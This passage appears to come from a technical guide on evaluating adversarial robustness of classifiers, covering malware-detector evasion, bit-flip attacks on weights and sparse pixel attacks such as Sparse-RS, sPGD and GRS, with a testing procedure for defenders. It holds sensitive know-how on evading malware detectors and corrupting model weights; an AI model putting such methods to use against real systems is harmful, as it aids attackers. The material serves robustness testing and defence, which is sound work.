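| Drebin, a linear detector | 77.3% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
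| Undefended network | 75.4% | 0.4% | 79.7% | 84.9% | 93.1% |
| Same network, adversarial training with k = 75 | 81.4% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepTrust's stronger network alone | 80.2% | 1.7% | 41.3% | 66.9% | 84.5% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 1.0% | 44.7% | 56.8% | 74.6% |

Adversarial training helps most at 25 changes, and its advantage over the undefended network shrinks to about 5 points at 100 changes. Combining two networks adds about 10 points of protection at the larger budgets and keeps false alarms within the limit.

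The attack success rates for DeepTrust are probably too low, however. The organisers' attack is a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of added and removed features and keeps those that lower the detector's output score. DeepTrust returns the score of one network at a time, so the attack gets no information about how close it is to fooling the other. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to this unpredictability. They did not test an attacker with access to both networks, who could use their gradients to lower both scores together. PAD-SMA also appeared much more robust until it was tested against a better attack.

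### When attackers gain new kinds of changes

Real attackers have to produce a working app, and one edit often adds several features. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) modelled this by letting the attacker copy code fragments from harmless apps into malware. Their results therefore have no feature budget, but do test how far adversarial training protects against other attacks. They hardened seven Android detectors with two white-box attacks, APG and REPLICANT. APG searches greedily for the best fragments for each app, while REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to learn a general strategy for choosing them.

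| Training attack | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT protects better against both attacks, even APG. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the more varied examples REPLICANT produces. APG always makes the same choices for a given app and detector, so it keeps using a small group of fragments, while REPLICANT chooses partly at random during training. Random rounding may have worked well on the Windows programs for the same reason.

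Variety did not help against fragments missing from training. When McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on half of the fragments, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time if the attacker was limited to the same half, and 91.3% if the attacker could use all of them. Training with the min-max objective covers only changes in the allowed set S, and here the attacker's set was twice as large as the one used in training. Likewise, a low success rate at a given feature budget applies only to the features the test let the attacker change.

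Routine updates, which detectors need because apps change over the years, can also erode robustness. McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with 400 recent apps and tested them over three years against a fixed attack strategy. The average success rate of the attacks rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the updates also included malware altered by an attack, the rate was 0.6%, and accuracy on unaltered apps was almost no lower than with ordinary updates. A strategy that adapted to the updated detectors would probably succeed more often.

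### Training with random and chosen flips in the weights

Bit flips in a model's weights can happen by accident or through an attack. Running a chip at a lower voltage saves energy but causes random errors in its memory, and some attackers can cause flips deliberately. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, trained image classifiers against both. The images stay unaltered in these experiments. Each training step works as follows:

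1. Clip all weights to a narrow range and convert them to 8-bit integers.
2. Compute the loss gradient with these weights.
3. Flip bits in a copy of the weights and compute the gradient again with the copy.
4. Combine the two gradients and use them to update the original weights, without the flips.

For random errors, step 3 flips each bit with probability p. For chosen errors, it runs a 10-step gradient attack to raise the loss, flipping at most k bits in total and at most one per weight. Both versions start flipping bits only after the ordinary loss has fallen below a set level, because early flips can stop the network from learning at all.

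Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has about 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits. With 1% of the bits flipped at random, its test error was 32.1% after training without clipping or flips, 7.0% with clipping alone and 6.4% with clipping and random flips. Clipping accounts for most of the gain. Without any flips at test time, the error stayed between 4.3% and 5.0%. Stutz and colleagues explain that a network with limited weights can't make confident predictions from a few large ones, so it has to rely on many weights and each flip does less damage.

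The next table gives the test error in percent after chosen flips, at several values of k. Each figure is the highest error from a large set of attack runs. Training with random or chosen flips also includes clipping. Training on chosen flips used a budget of 160 on CIFAR-10 and 240 on MNIST.

| Dataset | Training | k = 80 | 160 | 240 | 320 | 480 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No clipping or flips | – | 91.2 | – | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
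| | Clipping | – | 20.5 | – | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| | Random flips | – | 14.7 | – | 33.9 | 54.2 | 80.4 |
| | Chosen flips | – | 15.2 | – | 26.2 | 55.1 | 77.4 |
| MNIST | No clipping or flips | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | – | – |
| | Clipping | 85.1 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 90.3 | – | – |
| | Random flips | 10.1 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 81.9 | – | – |
| | Chosen flips | 10.1 | 19.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 | – | – |

### Why random flips may not protect against chosen ones

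On the CIFAR-10 network without clipping, about 440,000 random flips left two thirds of the predictions correct, while 160 chosen flips reduced its accuracy to chance. Random errors almost never produce such damaging combinations. If an attacker needs a particular set of 160 bits, flipping 1% of all bits at random flips only one or two of them on average. Training on random flips lowers the average loss over many harmless combinations, but a low average is weak evidence that the loss on the worst combination is also low.

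Training on random flips can still help indirectly against chosen ones. The CIFAR-10 network in the table trained with 2% of its bits flipped at random, or about 880,000, including roughly 110,000 in the most significant position. So many errors forced it to rely less on any single weight. It did about as well against 160 and 480 chosen flips as the network trained on chosen flips.

Training on random flips does not help reliably, though. On MNIST, the network trained on random flips had an error of 10.1% at k = 80 but 69.9% at k = 160, while the network trained on chosen flips had an error of 19.4% at k = 160. Testing only at k = 80 would have shown no difference between the two methods. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, training on random flips gave a slightly higher error at k = 80 than clipping alone (58.1% compared with 54.5%).

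Stutz and colleagues found that training on flips chosen by an attack is very sensitive to the attack's settings. They also found that allowing more flips during training did not improve robustness on CIFAR-10, because training became too hard. On TinyImageNet, every method had an error above 96% at 240 flips.

### Sweeps that cover only some of the stored bits

A sweep over numbers of flips can also overstate robustness if the attack misses more damaging flips. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with clipping, an attack that could flip any 320 bits raised the error to at most 35.2%, while an attack confined to the first layer raised it to 60.8%. The unrestricted attack could have made the same flips but did not find them. Stutz and colleagues therefore also attacked the most vulnerable layers separately and reported the worst result.

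A search that leaves out part of the memory can miss damaging bit flips there. Models stored as 8-bit integers often keep a few small groups of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases, which are constants added to a layer's outputs. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* studied six convolutional networks, five for images and one for speech, and found that the 8-bit numbers held 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits. But a random flip in a typical group of biases had 65 to 12,000 times as large an effect on the class scores as one in the 8-bit numbers, measured as the average squared change. In ResNet18, one of the six, a single flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points in the high-precision numbers and 0 points in the 8-bit ones. Four large language models were also more sensitive to flips in their high-precision numbers.

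If the high-precision numbers hold 0.2% of the stored bits, 64 flips spread randomly over all the bits miss them entirely about 88% of the time, so the median result looks harmless. A tester should therefore run a separate sweep for each type of stored number. Bit positions matter too. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* showed that flipping two sign bits ruined an ImageNet classifier.

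Stutz and colleagues converted every parameter to low precision, including the biases, so their results do not show that the same training would protect a model that keeps its biases at 32 bits.

### Flips in the bytes of an image

A literature search found no study that trains a classifier against chosen bit flips in its input images. Stutz and colleagues trained on random flips. They tested on CIFAR-10 images with a random 0.5% of the bits flipped, or about 123 of 24,576 per image. A network trained with random flips only in its weights had an error of 22.4% on these images. Also flipping a random 0.1% of the image bits during training lowered this error to 9.1% but raised the error on clean images from 4.6% to 5.5%. This training may not protect against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. One network tolerated hundreds of thousands of random flips in its weights but failed after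 160 chosen ones.

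## Choosing attacks strong enough for the test

A successful sparse attack proves that the model is vulnerable, because running the altered image through the model shows the wrong label. If an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack can leave that limit far too high.

The digit classifier ABS, for example, runs 50 steps of optimisation, repeated 1,000 times, to classify a single image. Calculating a gradient through all of these steps takes too much compute, so its developers tested it with black-box attacks. When their attack could change 12 pixels, ABS still classified 69% of 100 test digits correctly. Croce and colleagues later attacked the same model with Sparse-RS at the same budget, and it classified only 45% correctly.

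Attacks can overestimate robustness but never underestimate it, so a tester can safely combine them. If an image counts as broken when any attack breaks it, adding another attack can lower the measured accuracy, but never below the true value. The only drawback is the extra computation, so the tester should choose attacks that fail on different images.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a white-box attack weaker than a black-box attack, even though the white-box attack has more information. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term for models whose gradients are not useful for generating adversarial examples. Sometimes the developer causes masking by design, for example by adding random changes to every input. A model can also learn it during training, so that its gradients point the attacker in the wrong direction.

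During adversarial training, the loss falls whenever the training attack fails, either because the model has fewer vulnerable pixels or because its gradient leads the attack away from them. Training can therefore produce a model that hides vulnerable pixels from that attack without removing them. Rerunning the same attack can't distinguish the two cases, so a test needs attacks that search differently. sAT and sTRADES were trained with sPGD, so an sPGD result alone is weak evidence that they are robust.

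### How the main test attacks search

An attack's compute is usually measured in forward passes per image. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two, so one step of sPGD, with one forward and one backward pass, counts as three.

CornerSearch, the black-box attack by Croce and Hein, first tests every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image. For each wrong class, it ranks these single-pixel changes by how far they shift the model's output towards that class. It then draws random combinations from the best 100, with the top change 199 times as likely to be drawn as the hundredth. It starts with pairs and adds a pixel whenever 1,000 combinations per class have failed.

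CornerSearch ranks the pixels only once, on the original image, so it may leave out a pixel that does damage only in combination with others. It also doesn't use failed combinations to choose better ones. On an undefended ImageNet model with k = 50, Croce and colleagues measured an error of 82.0% under CornerSearch with 600,000 forward passes, and 98.2% under Sparse-RS with 10,000.

Sparse-RS starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them, changes the same number of other pixels, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. With k = 20, it first swaps 16 pixels at a time and gradually reduces this to one. It doesn't use gradients, so misleading ones can't affect it. But it chooses pixels at random, so it is slow when there are many to choose from. Zhong and Liu found that the number of images it broke was still rising when it reached their limit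 of 10,000 steps.

σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, looks for the smallest number of changed colour values. A gradient can't reduce a plain count of changes, so σ-zero uses a smooth substitute in which a change of size δ counts as δ² / (δ² + 0.001). A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.003 as 0.009. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss plus the smooth count, which is divided by the number of values in the image.
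2. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, take a step that lowers the sum, and clip the values to the valid range.
3. Undo every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold slightly if the image now fools the model, and lower it otherwise.

At the end, σ-zero returns the successful image with the fewest changes. It must undo small changes along the way, because the smooth count alone tends to leave tiny changes in every value. One run gives a result for every budget, which saves time when testing a whole curve. But σ-zero follows the gradient without checking whether each step helps, so gradient masking can mislead it. With its default settings and k = 20, σ-zero left 78.4% of images correctly classified on sAT and 85.8% on sTRADES, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

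Zhong and Liu's ensemble, sAA, runs sPGD with the unprojected gradient, then sPGD with the projected gradient, then Sparse-RS. Each attack gets 10,000 steps and targets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Testing an image that survives all three takes 70,000 forward passes.

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 image | Uses gradients | Steps | Most forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
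| CornerSearch, up to k = 20 | No | One scan, then random combinations | About 198,000 |
| Sparse-RS | No | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| σ-zero | Yes | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| sPGD, one version | Yes | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| sAA | Partly | 3 × 10,000 | 70,000 |

### White-box and black-box attacks at k = 20

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the three attacks in sAA on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the robust accuracy of four models at k = 20, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

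| Model | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against dense attacks | 9.4% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Trained against changes of limited straight-line length | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| sAT | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| sTRADES | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% |

On the two models that were not trained against sparse attacks, the attacks give similar results, and combining them helps. On sAT and sTRADES, the two sPGD versions miss a large share of the images that Sparse-RS breaks and break almost none that it misses, although they account for six sevenths of sAA's maximum computation. Running only the two sPGD versions would have given a robust accuracy of 73.6% for sAT and 80.3% for sTRADES.

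*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, and these results fit that view. Sparse-RS beats the better sPGD version by about 2 points on the model trained against dense attacks, 19 points on sTRADES and 40 points on sAT. The 40-point lead means that sAT's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, whereas the 2-point lead could be due to random search suiting that model slightly better.

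But a black-box attack can still be weak. Zhong and Liu ran CornerSearch against an sTRADES model on 1,000 images. It left 69.9% of them correctly classified and took about ten times as long as Sparse-RS, which left 61.8% on the full test set.

### What the gradient gets wrong

Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the shape of the sparse budget. After each gradient step, the attack has to cut its changes back to k pixels, which can take it far from the gradient direction. But this happens on every model, so it doesn't explain why sPGD works well on some models and badly on sAT and sTRADES.

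*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* provides a better explanation. It compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects of single changes partway through an attack. The measurements cover which pixels to add, which changed pixels to restore, and which colours to use.

| Measurement | Nine models trained against dense or similar attacks | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to add: rank correlation of predicted and true gain | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
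| Pixels to restore: rank correlation of predicted and true loss | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Colour: how often the suggested colour is the best of eight | 26% to 36% | 13% | 11% |

On sAT and sTRADES, using the gradient to choose a colour finds the best one no more often than choosing at random, which would find it 12.5% of the time. Using the gradient to choose pixels is worse than choosing at random. sPGD accepts every step, so it follows the gradient's rankings even though they don't work.

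The pattern also holds across 12 CIFAR-10 models. The better the gradient ranked the pixels to restore, the better sPGD did compared with Sparse-RS (rank correlation 0.94). The measurements cover only images that had survived almost 1,000 steps, which are the ones on which a tester most needs a strong attack. The gradient may be more reliable on images that break quickly.

### Why accepting by loss matters so much

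An attack can succeed despite bad suggestions if it checks each one before accepting it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how much this checking matters with a simplified image in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels are useful. The attack needs 10 useful pixels among its 20 changes, and the gradient gives no information about which pixels are useful.

An attack that accepts every step then draws sets of 20 pixels at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 pixels, and the chance that any given 10 are all useful is at most (50/1,024)^10. Each step therefore has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of success.

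Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. If none of its pixels is useful yet, any swap that brings in one of the 50 useful pixels helps. About 5% of swaps do, so the expected wait is 20 steps. With nine useful pixels, the swap has to remove one of the 11 useless pixels and add one of the 41 remaining useful ones. About 2.2% of swaps do both, so the expected wait is about 45 steps. The ten waits add up to about 300 steps.

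This comparison assumes that each useful pixel contributes the same amount regardless of the others. That is a simplification, but a reasonable one, because on the real models the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and restoring the other.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack that uses the gradient to propose changes and the model's output to decide whether to accept them. The model is wrong once the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, falls below zero.

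1. Choose k random pixels, give them random colours, and run the model to get the margin and a gradient.
2. For every unchanged pixel, find the extreme colour that the gradient favours and the predicted fall in the margin.
3. For every changed pixel, predict how much the margin would rise if the pixel got its original colour back.
4. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, favouring large predicted falls, and the same number of changed pixels to restore, favouring small predicted rises. Leave out any pixel already proposed since the last accepted swap.
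5. Run the model on the new image. If the margin is lower, accept the swap and use the new gradient. If not, go back to the previous image and draw again.
6. Stop when the model misclassifies the image or the steps run out.

In step 2, a grey pixel might have a value of 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the margin's gradient there is +0.5, turning the pixel black should lower the margin by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the gradient is −0.5, turning it white should lower the margin by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

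The draws in step 4 are random to limit the harm a bad ranking can do. Each pixel has weight exp(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations its score is above the average and T is the temperature setting. GRS uses T = 4 when choosing pixels to add, so a pixel four standard deviations above the average is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At T = 1, it would be 55 times as likely.

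The harm a misleading ranking can do also depends on T. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the useful pixels score one standard deviation below the average. At T = 4, GRS would still propose useful pixels at least 75% as often as a blind search, but at T = 1 this lower bound falls to 22%.

GRS uses T = 1 for pixels to restore, because their ranking was much more reliable on ImageNet than the ranking of pixels to add. On four adversarially trained models, its correlation with the true effects was between 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add. On one of these models, the top 0.1% of pixels to add were predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020. Using T = 1 for pixels to add as well made GRS weaker, leaving 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly classified on two ImageNet models instead of 7.4% and 7.8%.

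### Results against sAA

The main comparison covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet with k = 50. Every attack had 10,000 steps, and GRS was not tuned on the test images. GRS broke significantly more images than sAA on eight settings, and the difference was not significant on nine others. GRS uses at most 30,000 forward passes per image, and sAA uses up to 70,000.

GRS was also 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than sAA on three CIFAR-10 models, but this overstates its advantage. In the timed runs, all three attacks in sAA were run on every image, whereas sAA normally skips images it has already broken.

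GRS was clearly weaker than sAA on the CIFAR-10 model in the table above that was trained against ℓ2-bounded perturbations. It left 6.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 4.7% for sAA. Outside the 18 main settings, GRS was also weaker on an undefended ImageNet model with k = 100, where it left 0.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.3% for sAA. On the same model with k = 50, it was significantly weaker with one of three random seeds.

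Two attacks with similar scores can break different images. On sAT, GRS left 34.8% of images correctly classified and sAA left 35.2%. Of the 2,000 images, however, GRS broke 66 that sAA missed, and sAA broke 58 that GRS missed. A tester should therefore run both if time allows.

The next table shows robust accuracy at k = 20 with parts of GRS removed. Some tests started from an earlier version of GRS, which restores pixels at T = 4, can propose the same pixel repeatedly, and spends a quarter of its steps adjusting colours. The two versions are equally strong overall on CIFAR-10.

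| Attack | Trained against dense attacks | Trained against limited straight-line length | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRS | 4.6% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| GRS, accepting every step | 26.1% | 24.4% | 87.2% |
| GRS, allowing repeated proposals | 4.5% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
| Earlier version | 4.3% | 6.3% | 58.0% |
| Earlier version, random pixels | 4.8% | 7.6% | 59.1% |
| Earlier version, random colours | 5.4% | 8.8% | 60.3% |
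| Earlier version, no use of the gradient | 7.5% | 12.2% | 61.8% |

Checking the loss before accepting a step matters far more than anything else, but not every attack needs it. sPGD accepts every step and leaves the model in the middle column with only 5.8% accuracy, while GRS without the check leaves it with 24.4%. sPGD builds up its pixel scores over many steps, which probably compensates for the missing check when the gradient is informative. When the gradient is misleading, the scores build up in the wrong direction.

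On sTRADES, the ranking of pixels to restore is misleading, so GRS keeps proposing the same bad swaps unless repeated proposals are banned.

On sTRADES, the measurements suggest that the gradient is useless for choosing pixels and colours, yet the earlier version gets weaker when either choice is made at random. This remains unexplained. The measurements were made one pixel at a time, early in the search, so the gradient may be more useful for swaps of several pixels or at later steps, but the paper doesn't test this.

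### How much robustness the attacks still miss

Even the best available attacks overstate the robustness of sTRADES. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered the measured robust accuracy from 58.0% to 55.3%. Combining two 10,000-step runs with different random seeds, and counting an image as broken if either run broke it, lowered it to 55.8%.

The gap is larger with patches. Two 3 × 3 patches fit within k = 20, so Zhong and Liu's result with them means that the true robust accuracy of sTRADES at that budget is at most about 47%, 11 points below the GRS result. GRS and Sparse-RS swap scattered pixels, so they are unlikely to assemble a solid block by chance, especially if a block does damage only when nearly complete.

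### A procedure for testers

Before starting, the tester should set aside at least 1,000 images that played no part in training the model or tuning the attacks. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 60%, chance alone can shift the result by about 3 points in either direction. For a pixel budget, the test can then proceed as follows:

1. Run GRS for 10,000 steps on every image that the model classifies correctly.
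2. Run Sparse-RS for 10,000 steps on the survivors, then both versions of sPGD. If GRS is not available, start with sAA.
3. Run a patch attack on the remaining survivors, with patches small enough to fit within k.
4. Restart GRS and Sparse-RS with new random seeds on whatever is left. Repeat until a restart breaks fewer than about 1% of all the images.
5. Check every success with separate code, and count an image as broken if any attack broke it.

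Sparse-RS needs different settings for different models. For adversarially trained models, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the cross-entropy loss and starts by swapping 80% of the changed pixels. For undefended models, it uses the margin loss and starts at 30%. σ-zero is a useful addition on ImageNet, where it was about as strong as GRS on two of five models, but its default settings are too weak for models trained against sparse attacks.

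Restarts are usually a better use of time than longer runs. In nine of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, two runs of 10,000 steps succeeded on more images than one run of 23,000. The longer run did slightly better on sAT and sTRADES, so both are worth running on models trained against sparse attacks.

The check in step 5 should load the original and the altered image and confirm that the model misclassifies the altered image in a fresh forward pass, that at most k pixels differ, and that every value lies in the valid range. If the attacker would have to store the image as an ordinary file, the tester should first round the values to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding can undo an sPGD success that depends on exact values, but it doesn't affect Sparse-RS, which uses only extreme colours.

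Some models need a modified attack. If a model's output is partly random, as with a detector that switches between two networks, a single forward pass can make a useless swap look good, so the tester should average several passes before accepting a swap. If part of the model blocks gradients, the tester should replace that part with a smooth approximation when computing them.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

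*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists what a tester should see if a model's gradients are useful. White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and attacks should succeed more often with more steps or larger budgets. An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed every time.

Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, narrowly beats the white-box attack sPGD on several models whose gradients are informative, so a small black-box lead doesn't necessarily mean that the white-box attack is weak. A lead of 10 points or more is a clear warning. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) describes a similar check using altered images made for another model. If these fool the model more often than a white-box attack on the model itself, the white-box attack is weak. The check takes only one forward pass per image, and it can work with sparse attacks.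 In Zhong and Liu's tests at k = 20, changes that sPGD made for one undefended network fooled another 40% to 57% of the time.

The tester should also plot the number of broken images against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps or restarts. Another warning sign is two attacks that each break many images the other misses, because a third attack would then probably break more. So is a patch attack that breaks more images than an attack on scattered pixels within the same budget.

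## Measuring success at several budgets and reading the curve

Every input has a breaking budget, the smallest number of changes that can make the model misclassify it. If an image has a breaking budget of 8 pixels, at least one change to 8 pixels causes a misclassification, but no change to 7 or fewer does. An input that the model already misclassifies has a breaking budget of 0.

Suppose a model gets one of ten test images wrong, and the other nine have breaking budgets of 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 12, 12, 20 and 31 pixels. A perfect attack breaks four of the nine at k = 5, five at k = 10 and eight at k = 20, so its success rate rises from 44% to 56% to 89%. Robust accuracy, which is measured over all ten images, falls from 50% to 40% to 10%.

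The true success rate at k is therefore the share of initially correct inputs whose breaking budget is at most k. Statisticians call a curve of this kind a cumulative distribution. It has two properties that help in checking a measured curve:

- The true curve never falls as k grows, because an attacker who may change 20 pixels is free to change only 10. If an attack succeeds on 60% of the inputs at k = 10 and 55% of the same inputs at k = 20, it has missed changes at k = 20 that it had already found at k = 10.
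- The measured curve lies on or below the true one for the tested inputs. A success at k proves that the breaking budget is at most k, while a failure proves nothing.

A tester can correct a falling curve by finding the smallest budget at which any attack broke each input, then counting that input as broken at that budget and every larger one. For example, a success from a patch attack that covers 18 pixels counts at every budget of 18 or more. The corrected curve can't fall, so the tester should look for falls in the raw results before correcting them.

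### One run per budget or one run for the whole curve

sPGD, Sparse-RS and GRS need a budget before they start, so a curve with five points takes five runs. Starting with the smallest budget saves time, because images that break there need no further attacks. Five runs can also find each image's breaking budget if it is at most 32 pixels. The tester attacks at k = 16, then at 8 or 24 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. The answer is still only an upper limit if the attack misses something.

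A smallest-change attack such as σ-zero estimates every image's breaking budget in one run. Sorting these estimates gives the whole curve, so the tester doesn't have to choose budgets in advance. But the curve can be far too low. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested an undefended CIFAR-10 model at k = 5, where σ-zero left 26.7% of the images correctly classified and sAA left 5.7%. At k = 10 the figures were 3.2% and 0.1%. Part of this gap may come from σ-zero counting colour values instead of pixels. A curve made from sorted estimates also never falls as the budget grows, even when the attack is weak, so the tester can't use a fall as a warning sign.

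The tester can combine the two approaches by running σ-zero once to find roughly where the curve rises, then running stronger fixed-budget attacks at five or six values of k in that range. The successful attacks can also help fill in the curve between those values. GRS and Sparse-RS change k pixels even when fewer would be enough, so the tester can restore the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the image misclassified. The number of pixels still changed is a new upper limit on that image's breaking budget. Trying each changed pixel once takes at most k forward passes, which is much less computation than the attack.

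### A sweep on two CIFAR-10 models

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran sAA at several budgets on sAT and on a model trained against dense attacks with ε = 8/255. The k = 0 row of the table contains clean accuracies from Zhong and Liu, which are used to calculate the success rates.

| Budget k | sAT, robust accuracy | sAT, success rate | L-infinity model, robust accuracy | L-infinity model, success rate |
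|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 13.7% | 44.3% | 49.3% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 29.9% | 23.6% | 73.0% |
| 15 | 47.2% | 44.1% | 10.8% | 87.6% |
| 20 | 35.2% | 58.3% | 6.3% | 92.8% |
| 30 | 19.5% | 76.9% | 0.7% | 99.2% |

The median breaking budget is the value of k at which the success rate reaches 50%. For sAT it lies between 15 and 20 pixels, and linear interpolation gives 15 + 5 × (50 − 44.1) / (58.3 − 44.1), or about 17. For the L-infinity model it is about 5. Breaking the typical image therefore takes about three times as many changed pixels on sAT as on the L-infinity model. The L-infinity model does worse because its training covered only small changes to each value.

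The results at k = 20 use 2,000 test images, those at the other budgets use 1,000, and the clean accuracies use the full test set of 10,000. These differences in sample affect the success rates most at small budgets. If sAT classified 86.7% of the 1,000 images correctly before the attack, which could happen by chance, the attack's success rate at k = 5 would be 15.9% instead of 13.7%. The same shift would raise the success rate at k = 30 by only 0.6 points.

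Both medians are also upper estimates, because sAA misses some adversarial changes. The paper reports how many images GRS or its earlier version broke that sAA did not, so the attacks can be combined. Together they leave sAT with a robust accuracy of 70.5%, 56.4%, 43.6%, 31.9% and 16.7% at the five budgets. Combining them lowers sAT's median from about 17 pixels to about 16, and the L-infinity model's median to just under 5.

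### A nearly flat curve from a weak attack

sAA owes its results on sAT almost entirely to Sparse-RS. The next table gives the robust accuracy of sAT under each of the three attacks in the combination.

| Budget k | Projected sPGD | Unprojected sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4% | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.8% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% |
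| 30 | 72.0% | 73.9% | 19.5% |

The median breaking budget is at most 30 pixels. At k = 30, projected sPGD leaves 720 of the 1,000 images correctly classified, and Sparse-RS breaks at least 525 of those 720. With projected sPGD alone, the success rate rises only from 4.9% at k = 5 to 14.8% at k = 30, and extending that trend in a straight line would put the median at about 120 pixels.

The misleading curve passes several simple checks because attack success never falls as the budget grows and the two versions of sPGD agree to within 2 points at every budget. This agreement is weak evidence, since both versions follow the same gradients and training has made sAT's gradients misleading. The L-infinity model's gradients are more useful, and projected sPGD leaves 52.8%, 31.3%, 17.6%, 9.4% and 1.3% of the images correctly classified, much closer to the sAA results. At k = 30, sAT therefore leads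 the L-infinity model by 71 points under projected sPGD, but by 19 points under sAA.

A flat curve could also come from a robust model. One way to check is to extend the sweep far beyond realistic budgets. At k = 1,024, the attacker can replace the whole CIFAR-10 image with a picture of something else, so the true success rate must be 100%. If the measured curve is still nearly flat at several hundred pixels, the attack is almost certainly failing.

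### What the shape of the curve shows

The attack success rate is zero at k = 0 for every model, so a plot of it doesn't show how much clean accuracy a defence loses. A plot of robust accuracy does, because its value at k = 0 is the clean accuracy. sAT is 2.9 points below the L-infinity model at k = 0 and 28.6 points above it at k = 5.

Whether sAT is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Zhong and Liu's undefended CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.9% and a robust accuracy of 0.5% at k = 10. If attackers alter a share *a* of all inputs with that budget, the undefended network's overall accuracy is 93.9 − 93.4*a* percent, and sAT's is 84.5 − 25.3*a* percent. sAT does better once *a* exceeds 9.4 / 68.1, or about 14%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If errors caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones, sAT becomes the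 better choice at a lower share.

The slope of the success-rate curve shows where the breaking budgets lie. The L-infinity model's curve rises by 24 points between k = 5 and k = 10, so about 24% of its correct images have a measured breaking budget of 6 to 10 pixels. For sAT, each step of five pixels up to k = 20 adds 14 to 16 points, so its breaking budgets are spread quite evenly and its robustness doesn't suddenly collapse at any budget. The undefended model's robust accuracy does collapse in the same sweep, from 20.6% at k = 3 to 0.6% at k = 8. A test at one budget, or a sweep that stopped too early, would miss such a drop.

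The curve also shows that training against a given budget does not guarantee robustness at smaller ones. sAT was trained on changes to 120 pixels, but attackers who can change only 30 break more than three quarters of the images it classifies correctly without an attack.

When two curves cross, the better model depends on the budget. Zhong and Liu's results on the full CIFAR-10 test set show this clearly for two models. One was trained against perturbations with a limited ℓ2 norm (straight-line length), using extra images from an image generator, and the other against perturbations with a limited ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes).

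| Budget k | Limited length, robust accuracy | Limited length, success rate | Limited sum, robust accuracy | Limited sum, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 54.7% | 43.2% | 43.3% |
| 15 | 22.1% | 76.8% | 28.0% | 63.3% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 16.8% | 78.0% |

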